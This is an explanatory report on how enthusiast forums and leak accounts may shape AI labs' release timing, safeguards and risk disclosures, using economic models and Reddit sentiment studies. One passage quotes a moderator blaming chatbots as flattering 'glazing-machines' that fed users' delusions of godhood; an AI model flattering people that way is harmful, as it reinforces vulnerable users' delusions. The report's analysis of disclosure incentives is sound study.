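# How enthusiast online communities shape AI labs' release and disclosure incentives

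## The communities, the leak accounts and the decisions labs make

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build the large AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Labs release new models several times a year. Enthusiast communities are groups of people who follow these launches as a hobby or as part of their craft and discuss them in public, mainly on Reddit (a site of topic forums, or subreddits, whose names start with "r/"), X (formerly Twitter) and Discord chat groups.

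Members of enthusiast communities look for traces of unannounced models, guess at launch dates and judge new models within hours of release. Lab employees post on the same sites, so it is plausible that this attention affects what labs do, by speeding up releases, making caution unpopular, or changing what labs tell the public about danger. This is hard to establish partly because "the community" is several groups that want different things.

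### Who the enthusiasts are

r/singularity is one of the biggest general forums. It takes its name from the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can predict what follows. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes it as a technology forum for AI, the future of humanity and speculative questions about both. New models are only part of the conversation. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter's digest of one month there, lists arguments about a robot half-marathon, basic income, consciousness and cyberattacks.

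The forum is not uniformly keen on AI either. According to the Latin Times, the founders of a smaller subreddit, r/accelerate, set it up as a pro-AI alternative to more sceptical places such as r/singularity. Yet even there, a moderator has complained about safety. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes the moderator, who had banned over 100 people for believing, roughly, that they had made a god or become one. The moderator blamed the models, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery).

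r/LocalLLaMA is more of a workshop. Its members run open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, covering March 2023 to January 2025, and then read a sample of the busiest relevant threads closely. Members wanted control, privacy and cheap experiments. They resented the "paternalistic" filters on commercial models and compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some saw safety regulation as a way for large companies to shut out everyone else. But members also complained that providers changed hosted models without notice and broke their work, and someone who wants a model to behave as it did yesterday isn't obviously asking for faster releases. One researcher did all the coding, on threads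 that the team had picked for their bearing on openness and development, so the study is good evidence that these views recur and no evidence of what share of members hold them.

r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI are product forums, where people mostly talk as users do, about what the thing can do, what it costs and what has changed. The Hive Index's *6 AI Tools communities on Reddit*, part of a directory of online communities, gives r/ClaudeAI about 1.1 million members and reproduces its notice that Anthropic doesn't control it.

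By contrast, many regulars on LessWrong, a separate website, think advanced AI could be catastrophic. They tend to want slower releases and fuller safety reports, and they notice when a report is late. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) calls LessWrong a rationalist forum and places it in the same loose network as the accelerationists, who want the technology to advance faster.

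X is where all of these people run into lab staff. Fischer and Mills (2026), in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, describe researchers and executives using it to announce papers, models and job moves before the press reports them. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned on X with a thread about his safety concerns, and the post drew over 100 million views. Discord is the main hub for groups devoted to particular tools, but many of its groups are closed to search engines, which makes it much harder to study.

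### How a rumour travels

A leak account is a social media account that posts clues about unreleased models or features. In August 2026, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described how such a clue typically spreads. It might begin with "leo", an account with more than 34,000 followers and its own Discord channel for discussing leaks, which Axios considers reliable. "Chubby", the account of Kim Isenberg, then picks up the post. Isenberg is an aggregator with more than 130,000 followers who reposts other people's AI news very quickly. Next, a commentator such as "Theo - t3.gg" speculates about what Chubby's post means. Other users then reply to one another, and a reader who arrives late sees dozens of accounts that seem to agree, though their claims may all come from one post.

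The article's examples show how little it takes for speculation to spread. A rumor went around that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model on some accounts. "Dario is cooking something..", someone wrote, meaning Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. About a day earlier, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, had theorized that Anthropic had finished training a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. News accounts were soon sharing his theory with siren emojis, which made it look much like an announcement.

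Other leak accounts get their information from software. Tibor Blaho (39,400 followers) reverse-engineers products to find features that a lab hasn't switched on, and TestingCatalog (73,000 followers) posts similar finds. Leaks also circulate in other languages. In October 2026, the Chinese technology writer 梦瑶 (2026), in *Anthropic和OpenAI新模型，被曝即将上线*, relayed users' rumours based on a Microsoft cloud catalogue and a GitHub employee's settings.

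Some of the material for rumours comes from labs and their staff, who post teasers, or hints about unreleased products. Enthusiasts can read almost anything as a teaser. When an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, people tried to work out from the post when the Astra model would launch, and some used numerology. Axios adds that the rumours are sometimes wrong, but doesn't estimate how often.

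### How few people this is

These are small numbers. Fischer and Mills call AI buffs a "tiny subset" of X's users and cite a Similarweb estimate that X had 125 million daily users on mobile in January 2026. Chubby's following equals about 0.1% of that figure. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, as Bareis (2026) notes in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how chatbots became the object of hype.

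Reddit's membership figures are larger but less informative. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* lists about 4.0 million members, of whom about 3.4 million joined in 2023 and 2024. Many of them may never have returned. In September 2025, Reddit replaced its public member counts with figures for visitors and contributions. Tubefilter (2025) quotes the company's explanation that subscriber numbers often reflected "a subreddit's age and not current activity". Member counts can also understate participation because people can usually post without joining, as Social Media Today reports.

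The number of people who write something is much lower. Lee and colleagues found 61,408 separate commenters on r/LocalLLaMA over almost two years. In the threads they sampled, the median commenter appeared once, and a small core wrote much of the discussion. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) studied 668,063 Reddit posts about AI products, 68.1% of them from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. They warn that such forums probably attract technically engaged early adopters and don't represent users in general.

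Any influence this audience has, then, must come from who is in it and who reads it. There is some sign that insiders care. OpenAI bought TBPN, a live technology show on X with a modest but well-connected audience, for a rumoured price in the "low hundreds of millions". In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that he pretty much trusted only two evaluations of language models, one of which was the r/LocalLLaMA comments section. Neither example involves a release decision, though. A lab can value an audience as a place to advertise or a source of free testing and still set its launch dates for other reasons.

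### What a lab gets to decide

The launch date is a lab's most visible choice, but the lab also decides earlier when to train a model and how long to hold it once it works. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. The following month Amodei also disclosed a delay in training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Outsiders can't resent a delay they don't know about, which is one reason leaks could matter even when nobody at the lab cares about the forums themselves. A rumour that a model is finished makes a private delay public, and the lab then has to explain itself or put up with the guessing.

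The lab next chooses who gets access. In a staged release, it opens a model to successively larger groups, which gives it time to find problems while few people can run into them. It can also let the public test a model under a codename, without saying who made it. Publishing the weights is the most drastic option because the lab can't undo it. Anyone with a copy can keep it and remove the model's refusals.

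A lab also sets safeguards, which limit what a released model will do. The model may refuse a request, or the system may pass it to a weaker model. Users experience this directly, sometimes when their requests are harmless, so safeguards are the form of caution most likely to annoy people who have no opinion about AI risk.

Labs also have to decide what to say about a model before its release. Economists call a public statement about a product that nobody can yet buy or use a preannouncement. It can keep customers from going to a competitor, but it also commits the lab. If the product falls short or arrives in pieces, the result is an expectation gap, the difference between what users had reason to expect and what they got. Labs differ in how they handle this, or at least say they do. One r/singularity post title listed by The Hive Index attributes to Amodei the statement "We don't vague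 post about models ahead of time," where "vague posting" means dropping hints. The Fable rumours show that people speculate about a lab's models even when the lab posts no hints.

Finally, a lab decides what to disclose about risk. It does this mainly in the system card, which some labs call a model card and which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The lab chooses both the contents and the timing, so the card can appear with the model, weeks later or not at all. Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily a complete one.

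### Three claims and their rivals

People who worry about the enthusiasts' influence usually have one or more of these claims in mind:

1. Enthusiasts reward speed. A lab that ships sooner gets more praise and attention, and labs bring launches forward to get it.
2. Enthusiasts punish caution. Delays, staged releases and strict safeguards bring complaints and lost users, and labs loosen up in response.
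3. Serving enthusiasts distorts safety communication. A lab words its warnings and system cards, or times them, to excite or placate this audience, and the public ends up with a worse picture of the risks.

Each claim links a reaction among enthusiasts to a response inside a lab. The reaction is easy to document because people post it publicly. The response is harder to document because outsiders don't attend the meetings where it happens, and labs have an incentive to describe their own motives favorably. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the lab's response, and collecting more angry posts does little to reduce it.

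Other pressures, most obviously competition, could produce the same behaviour. Enthusiasts spend much of their time comparing labs, so a lab that hurries to beat a rival will please them whether or not it was thinking of them. Bareis argues that this contest is partly theatre, a spectacle of battling giants built up by executives and the press. He draws on company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times coverage between November 2022 and August 2024. He also describes the audience as a "complicit collaborator" without which hype can't take off, but he takes that from theory. His material comes from the promoters, so it can't show how much their followers influenced them.

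Revenue's influence is harder to separate from the community's, because many enthusiasts are paying customers. When a subscriber complains on r/ClaudeAI about a refusal and cancels, the lab may notice only the lost sale, not the complaint. Investors matter too. They want to see growth and a lead over rivals, and according to Bareis, hype attracts them. A teaser that seems meant for fans may actually be aimed at potential investors.

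A shortage of computing capacity can look like caution. A lab without enough chips to serve everyone will open access in stages and cap usage, and it may prefer to give safety as the reason. It may also delay a launch it would otherwise have made.

Governments can also require tests, restrict who may use a model or make a lab expect trouble if it releases one. Members of r/LocalLLaMA objected to SB 1047, a California bill, because they thought its "kill switch" requirement was incompatible with open distribution. When a lab holds a model back because of government pressure, forum members may be furious without affecting the outcome. Their influence is easier to judge when the pressures on a lab conflict, such as when a regulator wants a safeguard that enthusiasts hate, or when enthusiasts want the return of a model that costs the lab money to keep running.

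## What economic theory predicts when a lab speaks to several audiences

Economists studied firms that talk to several audiences long before AI labs existed. In the 1980s they asked why a company would announce a product it can't yet sell, when anyone should believe a claim that takes no money or effort to make, and what buyers should conclude from silence. In 2013, researchers at Oxford added a model of teams racing to build AI. The audiences in these theories are mostly customers, investors, rivals and regulators. None of the theories includes hobbyists, so the figures below for enthusiasts' reactions are invented. They show how strong a reaction would have to be to change a lab's decision.

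### Announcing a product before it exists

Some products are worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones, which economists call a network effect. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that this can keep a better product out of a market. Its first users would be incompatible with almost everyone else, so people may stay with the old product even if they would all eventually gain by switching. Announcing the new product before launch can be enough to change whether people adopt it.

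賴孚權 (2009), in the lecture notes *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"*, explains how announcing a product early affects adoption. New users arrive at a steady rate, choose one product and stay with it. They don't know a new product is coming unless the firm announces it. If it does, some of them wait, so the new product launches with users ready to join and the old one never gets them. Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, described the same two effects and thought they could determine whether a product succeeds or fails.

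Suppose one user arrives each month, and the monthly benefit of a product equals its number of users. With discounting at 10% a month, a permanent benefit is worth ten times its monthly size, and growth of one user a month adds another 100. If the old product has 12 users when the new one launches, joining the old one is worth 120 even if nobody else ever does. The new product starts with no users, so joining it is worth only 100 even if everyone chooses it from then on. New users therefore keep choosing the old product.

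Suppose the firm announces three months early and the three people who arrive in that time wait. The old product stays at 9 users, so joining it is worth 90 to someone if nobody joins after them. The new product has 3 users at launch and is worth 130, or about 96 to the first of the three, who had to wait the full three months. That person is better off waiting, but only if the others wait too. If they expect everyone else to choose the old product as usual, joining it is worth 190 and the announcement has no effect.

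The firm therefore has to persuade people that others are waiting. An enthusiast community might help, since a public launch countdown by thousands of users is decent evidence of what others will do.

It's debatable how well this fits AI. Chatbots have fairly weak network effects, and a subscriber can switch between Claude and ChatGPT on the same day. Lock-in is more plausible for companies that have built software around one lab's models. But even without network effects, a teaser can be worth posting if it persuades a subscriber to put off cancelling for a month, because the lab keeps that month's fee. A lab that already has the best model has less to gain from a teaser, because its own customers may put off buying its current products.

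Farrell and Saloner called the welfare effects of early announcements ambiguous. Users of the new product may gain, while those who can't leave the old one are stranded on a network that has stopped growing.

*Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) drops the assumption that every announcement is true and customers always believe it. Vaporware is promised software that misses its release date, usually by a lot, but Levy used the word for deliberately false announcements. In the model, a firm will have an upgrade ready in period 3, 4 or 5, and customers don't know which. Customers who expect the upgrade soon will buy the firm's current product to join its network early, so a slow firm can profit by claiming to be a fast one. To do this, it needs a reputation for honesty, which it damages when the date passes with no upgrade and customers learn to trust its announcements less.

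Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that 47% of 123 important software products announced before launch between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. Ordinary development delays could explain this without any intent to deceive.

Audiences can learn to tell better promises from worse ones. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treated announcements as costless talk and found that a firm's concern for its reputation can still make them partly informative about quality. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, found from share prices that investors valued announcements that contained evidence and ignored those the firm could easily reverse.

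Enthusiasts might play the same role as those investors. Mukherjee, in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media*, argues that watchful consumers and media penalize firms for vaporware after the fact. If so, enthusiasts who remember every missed release date should make labs more careful about promising one. Mukherjee also notes that online discussion can lead people to expect things of a coming product that don't match what the firm privately knows. A lab may then have to disappoint people about something it never promised.

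### When a missed date makes a lab ship

Suppose a lab has a working model and could spend another month testing it. The testing would remove a 5% chance of a failure that would cost the lab $160 million, so its expected value is 0.05 × $160 million = $8 million. A quiet delay costs $6 million in lost sales and ground lost to rivals, so the lab waits and comes out $2 million ahead in expectation.

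Now suppose the lab has announced a release date. Missing it would lose the lab another 4 in goodwill, bringing the total loss from delay to 10. Testing is still worth only 8, so the lab ships.

The lab waits if *pL* is greater than *c* + *g*, where *p* is the chance of failure, *L* the loss from a failure, *c* the cost of a quiet delay and *g* the goodwill lost by waiting. If *L* is 160, *c* is 6 and *g* is 4, goodwill changes the decision only when the chance of failure is between 3.75% and 6.25%. Below that range the lab would ship even with no goodwill at stake, and above it the lab waits despite the lost goodwill. If angrier fans raised *g* to 6, the upper limit would rise to 7.5%. A quick release after angry forum posts is still weak evidence that the anger mattered, because the lab may have been about to ship anyway.

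Enthusiasts also react to bad launches. If a failure would lose the lab 40 in goodwill on top of the 160, testing is worth 10 and the lab is indifferent between releasing now and waiting to test. If the loss of goodwill would be any larger, the lab waits. A community that resents broken models more than late ones would therefore push the lab towards caution. The members of r/LocalLLaMA who complained about providers changing models without notice might have this preference.

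The 160 covers only the lab's own losses. Suppose the same failure would also cost outsiders 300. Counting everyone's losses, testing is worth 0.05 × 460 = 23, far more than either kind of delay costs, but the lab has no financial reason to count the outsiders' share unless a court or regulator makes it. This gap would exist without enthusiasts, but in the example their presence leads a lab that would have waited out of self-interest to release without waiting.

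A lab that foresees the problem can decline to name a date, or name a later one than it needs. Leaks make the first option less reliable if people hold the lab to a date that came from somebody else. Some evidence suggests that missed dates are costly in general. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed launch deadlines and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average. That figure reflects shareholders' reactions, including to whatever the delay revealed about the product, and doesn't measure the goodwill of fans.

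### The race with rivals

One risk of quietly delaying a release is that a rival may release a model first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and a careless winner may cause a disaster.

Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

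In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because cutting corners gains a team little when ability decides most races.

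Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own ability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

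The paper stresses that information makes the race more dangerous, but leaks don't necessarily do so. Labs presumably know a good deal about their own models already, so a leak about a rival moves them from the second column, where each lab knows only its own capability, towards the third, where everyone knows everything. The differences between these columns are small, and in one case the third is less dangerous. When everyone knows everything, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so learning that second place is far behind can make it more careful.

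Enmity matters much more. For two teams that know only their own ability, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 50%. In the model, a crowd that ranks labs every week would raise the risk if it made coming second more painful, through lost status or recruits, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The model shows that a dangerous race can develop without any audience. Its percentages aren't forecasts, because it assumes a single race with one winner and no buyers who prefer a safer product. Real labs release several AI models a year, and a lab that comes second still has customers.

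### Warning fans and regulators at once

A public warning about a model reaches fans, customers, investors and regulators at the same time. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when such a statement can be believed. Cheap talk means claims that cost nothing to make, can't be verified and aren't binding.

In one model, a speaker knows which of two situations holds. Each of two audiences chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the truth. The audiences understand the speaker's incentives, and the speaker has no long-term reputation to protect. Talk is credible if, in both situations, the speaker does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. When the speaker addresses both audiences in public, the gains and losses from each add up. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speaker's gains from telling the first audience the truth rather than a lie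 in situations 1 and 2, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the corresponding gains from the second audience, then public honesty requires *v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

A speaker who would be honest with each audience alone will be honest with both together. But a speaker who would not be honest with one audience alone can still be honest when both are listening. A firm always wants a potential competitor to think the market is poor, so the competitor can't believe what the firm tells it privately. If investors are also listening and the firm cares more about them, the competitor can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. If the firm cares more about the competitor, investors can't trust its public statements either, which they call subversion.

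Suppose a lab has either a dangerous model or an ordinary one. Issuing a public warning lowers the lab's payoff by 5, because it brings regulation. Hiding a real danger lowers it by 6, through accidents and later trouble with regulators. Keeping quiet about an ordinary model leaves it unchanged. Suppose also, for now, that fans react the same way to every warning, whether or not past warnings were justified.

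| Fans' reaction to a warning | Dangerous model: warn / stay quiet | Ordinary model: warn / stay quiet | What the lab does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 / −6 | −5 / 0 | Warns only about the dangerous model |
| +3 | −2 / −6 | −2 / 0 | Warns only about the dangerous model |
| +6 | +1 / −6 | +1 / 0 | Warns about both |
| −2 | −7 / −6 | −7 / 0 | Warns about neither |

Fans might reward a warning because "too dangerous to release" sounds like "very powerful". The lab is honest for any reaction between −1 and 5, so a reward of 3 doesn't affect its honesty. This is one-sided discipline, because the lab would call every model dangerous if it spoke only to fans, and the threat of regulation stops it. A reward of 6 outweighs that threat, so the lab calls every model dangerous. At −2, the fans' annoyance makes the lab hide a real danger. Both cases are subversion, because the fans' reaction makes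 an otherwise honest lab dishonest.

Fans' excitement can also make a lab more honest. Suppose a lab loses 5 by issuing a warning but only 3 by hiding a danger, perhaps because regulators rarely find out. A lab speaking to regulators alone would keep quiet about a dangerous model. If fans reward warnings by 3, the net loss from warning falls to 2, so the lab warns. It still has no reason to warn about an ordinary model. In this example, the lab tells the truth only when it addresses both audiences together. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and their example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

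A lab may also prefer to be vague. In another of their examples, a boss wants two candidates for a promotion to stay at the firm. Each will stay as long as there is a decent chance of getting the job, so the boss does best by revealing nothing. Something similar could happen if fans assume by default that the next model will be astonishing while regulators assume it will be routine. Any clear statement would then disappoint the fans or alarm the regulators, while a cryptic post would do neither.

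In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play the game in a laboratory and found that adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first. The simpler theoretical results depend on there being only two possible situations. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three and found cases where a speaker can convey information in private but cannot make a credible public statement. Since AI models can have more than two levels of danger, a lab that is frank with every audience in private might still be unable to say anything believable on X.

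Fans will eventually stop rewarding warnings that keep turning out to be false. Suppose one model in five is dangerous. At a reward of 6, the lab warns about every model, so fans learn nothing from a warning and still put the chance of danger at 20%. If their reward depends on how far they believe the warning, it falls to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. This is less than the loss of 5 from regulation, so the lab no longer gains from false warnings. But if it stopped giving them, fans would believe its warnings again and the reward would return to 6.

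The stable result is in between. Out of 100 models, the lab warns about all 20 dangerous ones and 4 of the 80 ordinary ones. A warning is then right five times out of six, the reward is 5, and the lab neither gains nor loses by adding a false warning. Warnings are therefore mostly honest when the audience is fairly sceptical.

The outcome is worse if regulators become sceptical at the same rate as fans, because a false warning then brings less regulation as well as less praise. The praise still outweighs the regulation as long as anyone believes the warning, so the lab warns about every model until both audiences ignore its warnings. A warning about a dangerous model then has no effect. If fans punish warnings instead, the lab issues none, and audiences have to interpret its silence.

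### Why silence can be bad news

A test result that outsiders can verify is different from cheap talk, because a lab can withhold it but can't fake it. Grossman and Milgrom independently argued in 1981 that, under the right conditions, sellers reveal everything. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom showed why buyers should expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

If five labs have models with safety scores from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest) and none publishes its score, the public assumes an average score of 3. The labs with 4 and 5 would look safer if they published, so they do. The public now assumes that a silent lab has a score of 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2, so the lab with 3 publishes. Then the lab with 2 publishes for the same reason. Only the lab with 1 stays silent, and the public can infer its score from its silence.

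This requires that publication be free, that the public care about the score and know it exists, and above all that published results be true. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives an auditor as an example of what might guarantee their truth. Dye (1986) likewise says in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. A system card is only partly verifiable. Outsiders can repeat some tests on the released model, but they can't easily check tests on earlier versions or find out which tests the lab ran and left out.

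Companies do withhold information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would keep back information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but not help a competitor. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information at all. In the five-score example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab never ran the test. A silent lab might then be hiding a bad score or have nothing to hide, and the public's best guess for its score is about 2.6. Labs with scores of 1 and 2 now stay quiet and pass for labs that didn't test. This also gives a lab some reason not to say which tests it has run.

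Publishing a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks could also help attackers, and publishing a training method could help rivals. If outsiders accept these as reasons for leaving out a section, the omission looks less suspicious, and a lab with something to hide can give the same reasons.

Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggests a way to detect that a firm was withholding information. Suppose investors learn bad news from another source, and the managers then publish figures showing that things are not quite that bad. The managers probably had the figures all along. In the five-score example, outside criticism might lower the guess for a silent lab to below 2, which would make publishing worthwhile for a lab with a score of 2.

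If enthusiasts demand coding scores on launch day and never ask about missing safety tests, labs will face pressure to reveal everything about coding but little pressure to reveal anything about safety. The LessWrong regulars who notice late reports add some pressure on safety, but only if a lab loses something when they complain.

### Predictions and what would count against them

Because fans and rivals often push a lab the same way, the most useful comparisons hold competition and revenue roughly constant, for example between a chatbot that the forums follow daily and a business product that they ignore. With that in mind, the theories give several things to look for:

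1. If missing a public date is costly, labs with one should more often ship models with known problems, and labs that have been burned should stop naming dates. Labs that let dates slip with no visible harm would count against this. The software record that Bayus, Jain and Rao compiled is already awkward for it, although some of those late products may simply not have worked.
2. Teasers should come mainly from labs that are behind, or around a rival's launch, when customers are most likely to leave. If labs tease just as much when they are ahead and nothing else is coming out, they are probably not doing it to make customers wait.
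3. Hints that turn out false should lose their effect. A forum that gets as excited about the tenth missed date as the first isn't behaving like the customers in Levy's model, and a lab would have little to fear from misleading it.
4. If fans reward warnings heavily, labs should warn about models that outside tests later show to be ordinary. It would count against this if warnings matched the outside results. It would also count against it if labs backed their warnings with steps that lose money, such as a long delay, though a shortage of chips could produce the same step.
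5. If fans punish warnings, dangers that a lab knew about should come out later through testers, leaks or accidents. Prompt warnings about models that fans were impatient to use would be evidence the other way.
6. Results that labs publish late should be worse than the ones they publish on time, and they should tend to appear after outside criticism. If late results look like all the others, the likelier explanation is that the lab was short of time or staff.
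7. Testing should get shorter when a rival is close. If enthusiasts add to the pressure, it should get shorter still when the rival's progress is public and people are talking about it. If labs cut testing by the same amount whether or not anything has leaked, the pressure is coming from the rival.

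## What studies of Reddit and X posts show about reactions to releases

Whether a lab can gain goodwill by shipping early depends on how much enthusiasts resent a late model compared with a broken one. The largest body of evidence comes from Rahimzadeh and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, who compared Reddit posts from before and after 35 model releases. Two other studies cover #Keep4o, a campaign on X against the removal of one OpenAI model. These studies provide a fair amount of evidence about what annoys people in a launch, but very little about how people react when a lab holds a model back.

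### Measuring reactions to 35 releases

Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied 668,063 opening posts, but not the replies, from 20 subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025. They left out deleted posts and chose forums tied to particular labs or products, such as r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI, so the sample doesn't include r/singularity.

OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b identified 363,546 posts that named a lab or a model. For posts that named only one, it also judged whether the author was positive, negative or neutral about it. To check these judgments, three people labelled 150 posts by hand. They agreed with one another reasonably well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched their majority label on 82% of the posts. Of its 27 errors, 21 were neutral posts that it labelled positive or negative, so the share of posts that express an opinion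 is probably a bit lower than the results suggest.

The model was instructed to treat speculation, curiosity and excitement about trying something as neutral unless the author reported a good or bad experience. A post from someone counting down the days to a launch would therefore be neutral, so the sentiment figures mostly measure what people think of models they have already used.

The same model also tagged posts with themes, such as "Expectation Gap" or "Pricing & Limits", from a list of 236 it had drawn up from the posts.

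For each release, the researchers compared posts about that lab's models over equal periods before and after the launch date. They based each lab's period on the gaps between its releases, which gave 46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic, 104 for Google and 25 for the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

### Launches that went well and badly

Over the whole period, 38% of posts were negative, 20% were positive and 42% were neutral. People whose chatbot works have less reason to post about it, so the changes around a release are more informative than the level. These are some of the larger ones, with GPT-4o for comparison:

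| Release | Posts before / after | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2,264 / 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 / 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 / 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 / 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | 3,371 / 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 2,695 / 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 / 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
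| Grok 3 | 331 / 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |

Claude 4 had the best reception. Anthropic released it together with the public version of Claude Code, a coding tool previously available only as a limited preview with a waitlist. In samples of 100 posts each, Claude Code came up in 13 posts on themes that faded after the launch and 64 posts on themes that grew. People seem to have been reacting at least as much to a tool they could now use for work as to the model inside it. Complaints about prices and usage limits still rose by 3.1 points.

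DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception among the releases in the table, mainly because people couldn't get it to work. Posts rose 19-fold, and many of the new posters ran into errors and downtime, though plenty of them admired the engineering and the price. The size of the change is uncertain because only 119 posts came from before the launch.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues trace the fall after Claude 4.1 mainly to a performance bug that Anthropic acknowledged in late August 2025 and to new weekly usage limits that took effect about three weeks after the release, rather than to the launch itself.

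GPT-5 drew complaints about worse performance, hype, and the loss of older models that people had built into their work or grown fond of.

GPT-4o is an odd case because overall sentiment showed no statistically significant change, yet the share of posts about an expectation gap rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase of any theme in the study. At the May 2024 launch, OpenAI demonstrated a model that could hold a spoken conversation and see through a phone's camera. Many users then opened ChatGPT and found neither feature available. One of them, in the researchers' paraphrase, described OpenAI's approach as "hype first, delivery whenever they feel like it".

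The theme figures are less reliable than the sentiment figures. The model scored each post only against the themes it had found in the same batch of about a thousand posts, and several themes overlap. After GPT-5.1, for example, "Perceived Limitations & Censorship" fell by 10.6 points while "Moderation Restriction Frustration" rose by 3.5, although a complaint about refusals would fit either theme. Some of the 19.4-point jump could also come from a change in labels. But the researchers also read a sample of the posts and found people repeatedly asking where the features from the demonstration were.

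### Do enthusiasts reward speed?

If enthusiasts rewarded labs simply for shipping, sentiment should usually improve after a release, and there is some sign that it does. Sentiment shifted by a statistically significant amount around 17 of the 35 releases, and the negative share fell in 11 of those cases. But most improvements were small. For OpenAI's eight releases after the original ChatGPT, the average change was 0.9 points more positive and 0.5 points less negative, which could not be distinguished from no effect. Eight releases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

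The best evidence that long waits between releases reduce goodwill toward a lab comes from the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when posts about OpenAI's models grew steadily more negative. If impatience was the cause, faster releases should have helped. But OpenAI released six more of the studied models by the end of 2025, and its share of negative posts was then 46%, up from 27% in late 2022. Anthropic released models at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025, and its share of negative posts fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. Since opinion of the two labs moved in opposite directions despite their similar pace, pace can't be the main thing people were judging.

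Releases often bring attention, which is a different kind of reward. The number of posts roughly tripled after Claude 4 and rose more than fivefold after Grok 3, from Elon Musk's lab xAI, even though much of the reaction to Grok 3 was hostile. The number fell after both Claude 4.1 and GPT-5.1. Still, a lab that mainly wants people to talk about it has some reason to ship whether or not the product is ready.

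This evidence suggests that enthusiasts like products they can access and use, and dislike losing a model they relied on or seeing a demonstration of something they can't have. The GPT-4o complaints don't quite show that enthusiasts push labs towards care rather than haste, because they were about a delay in getting features that OpenAI had already demonstrated. OpenAI could have avoided them by demonstrating the features later or by releasing them sooner, which is the kind of haste people worry about.

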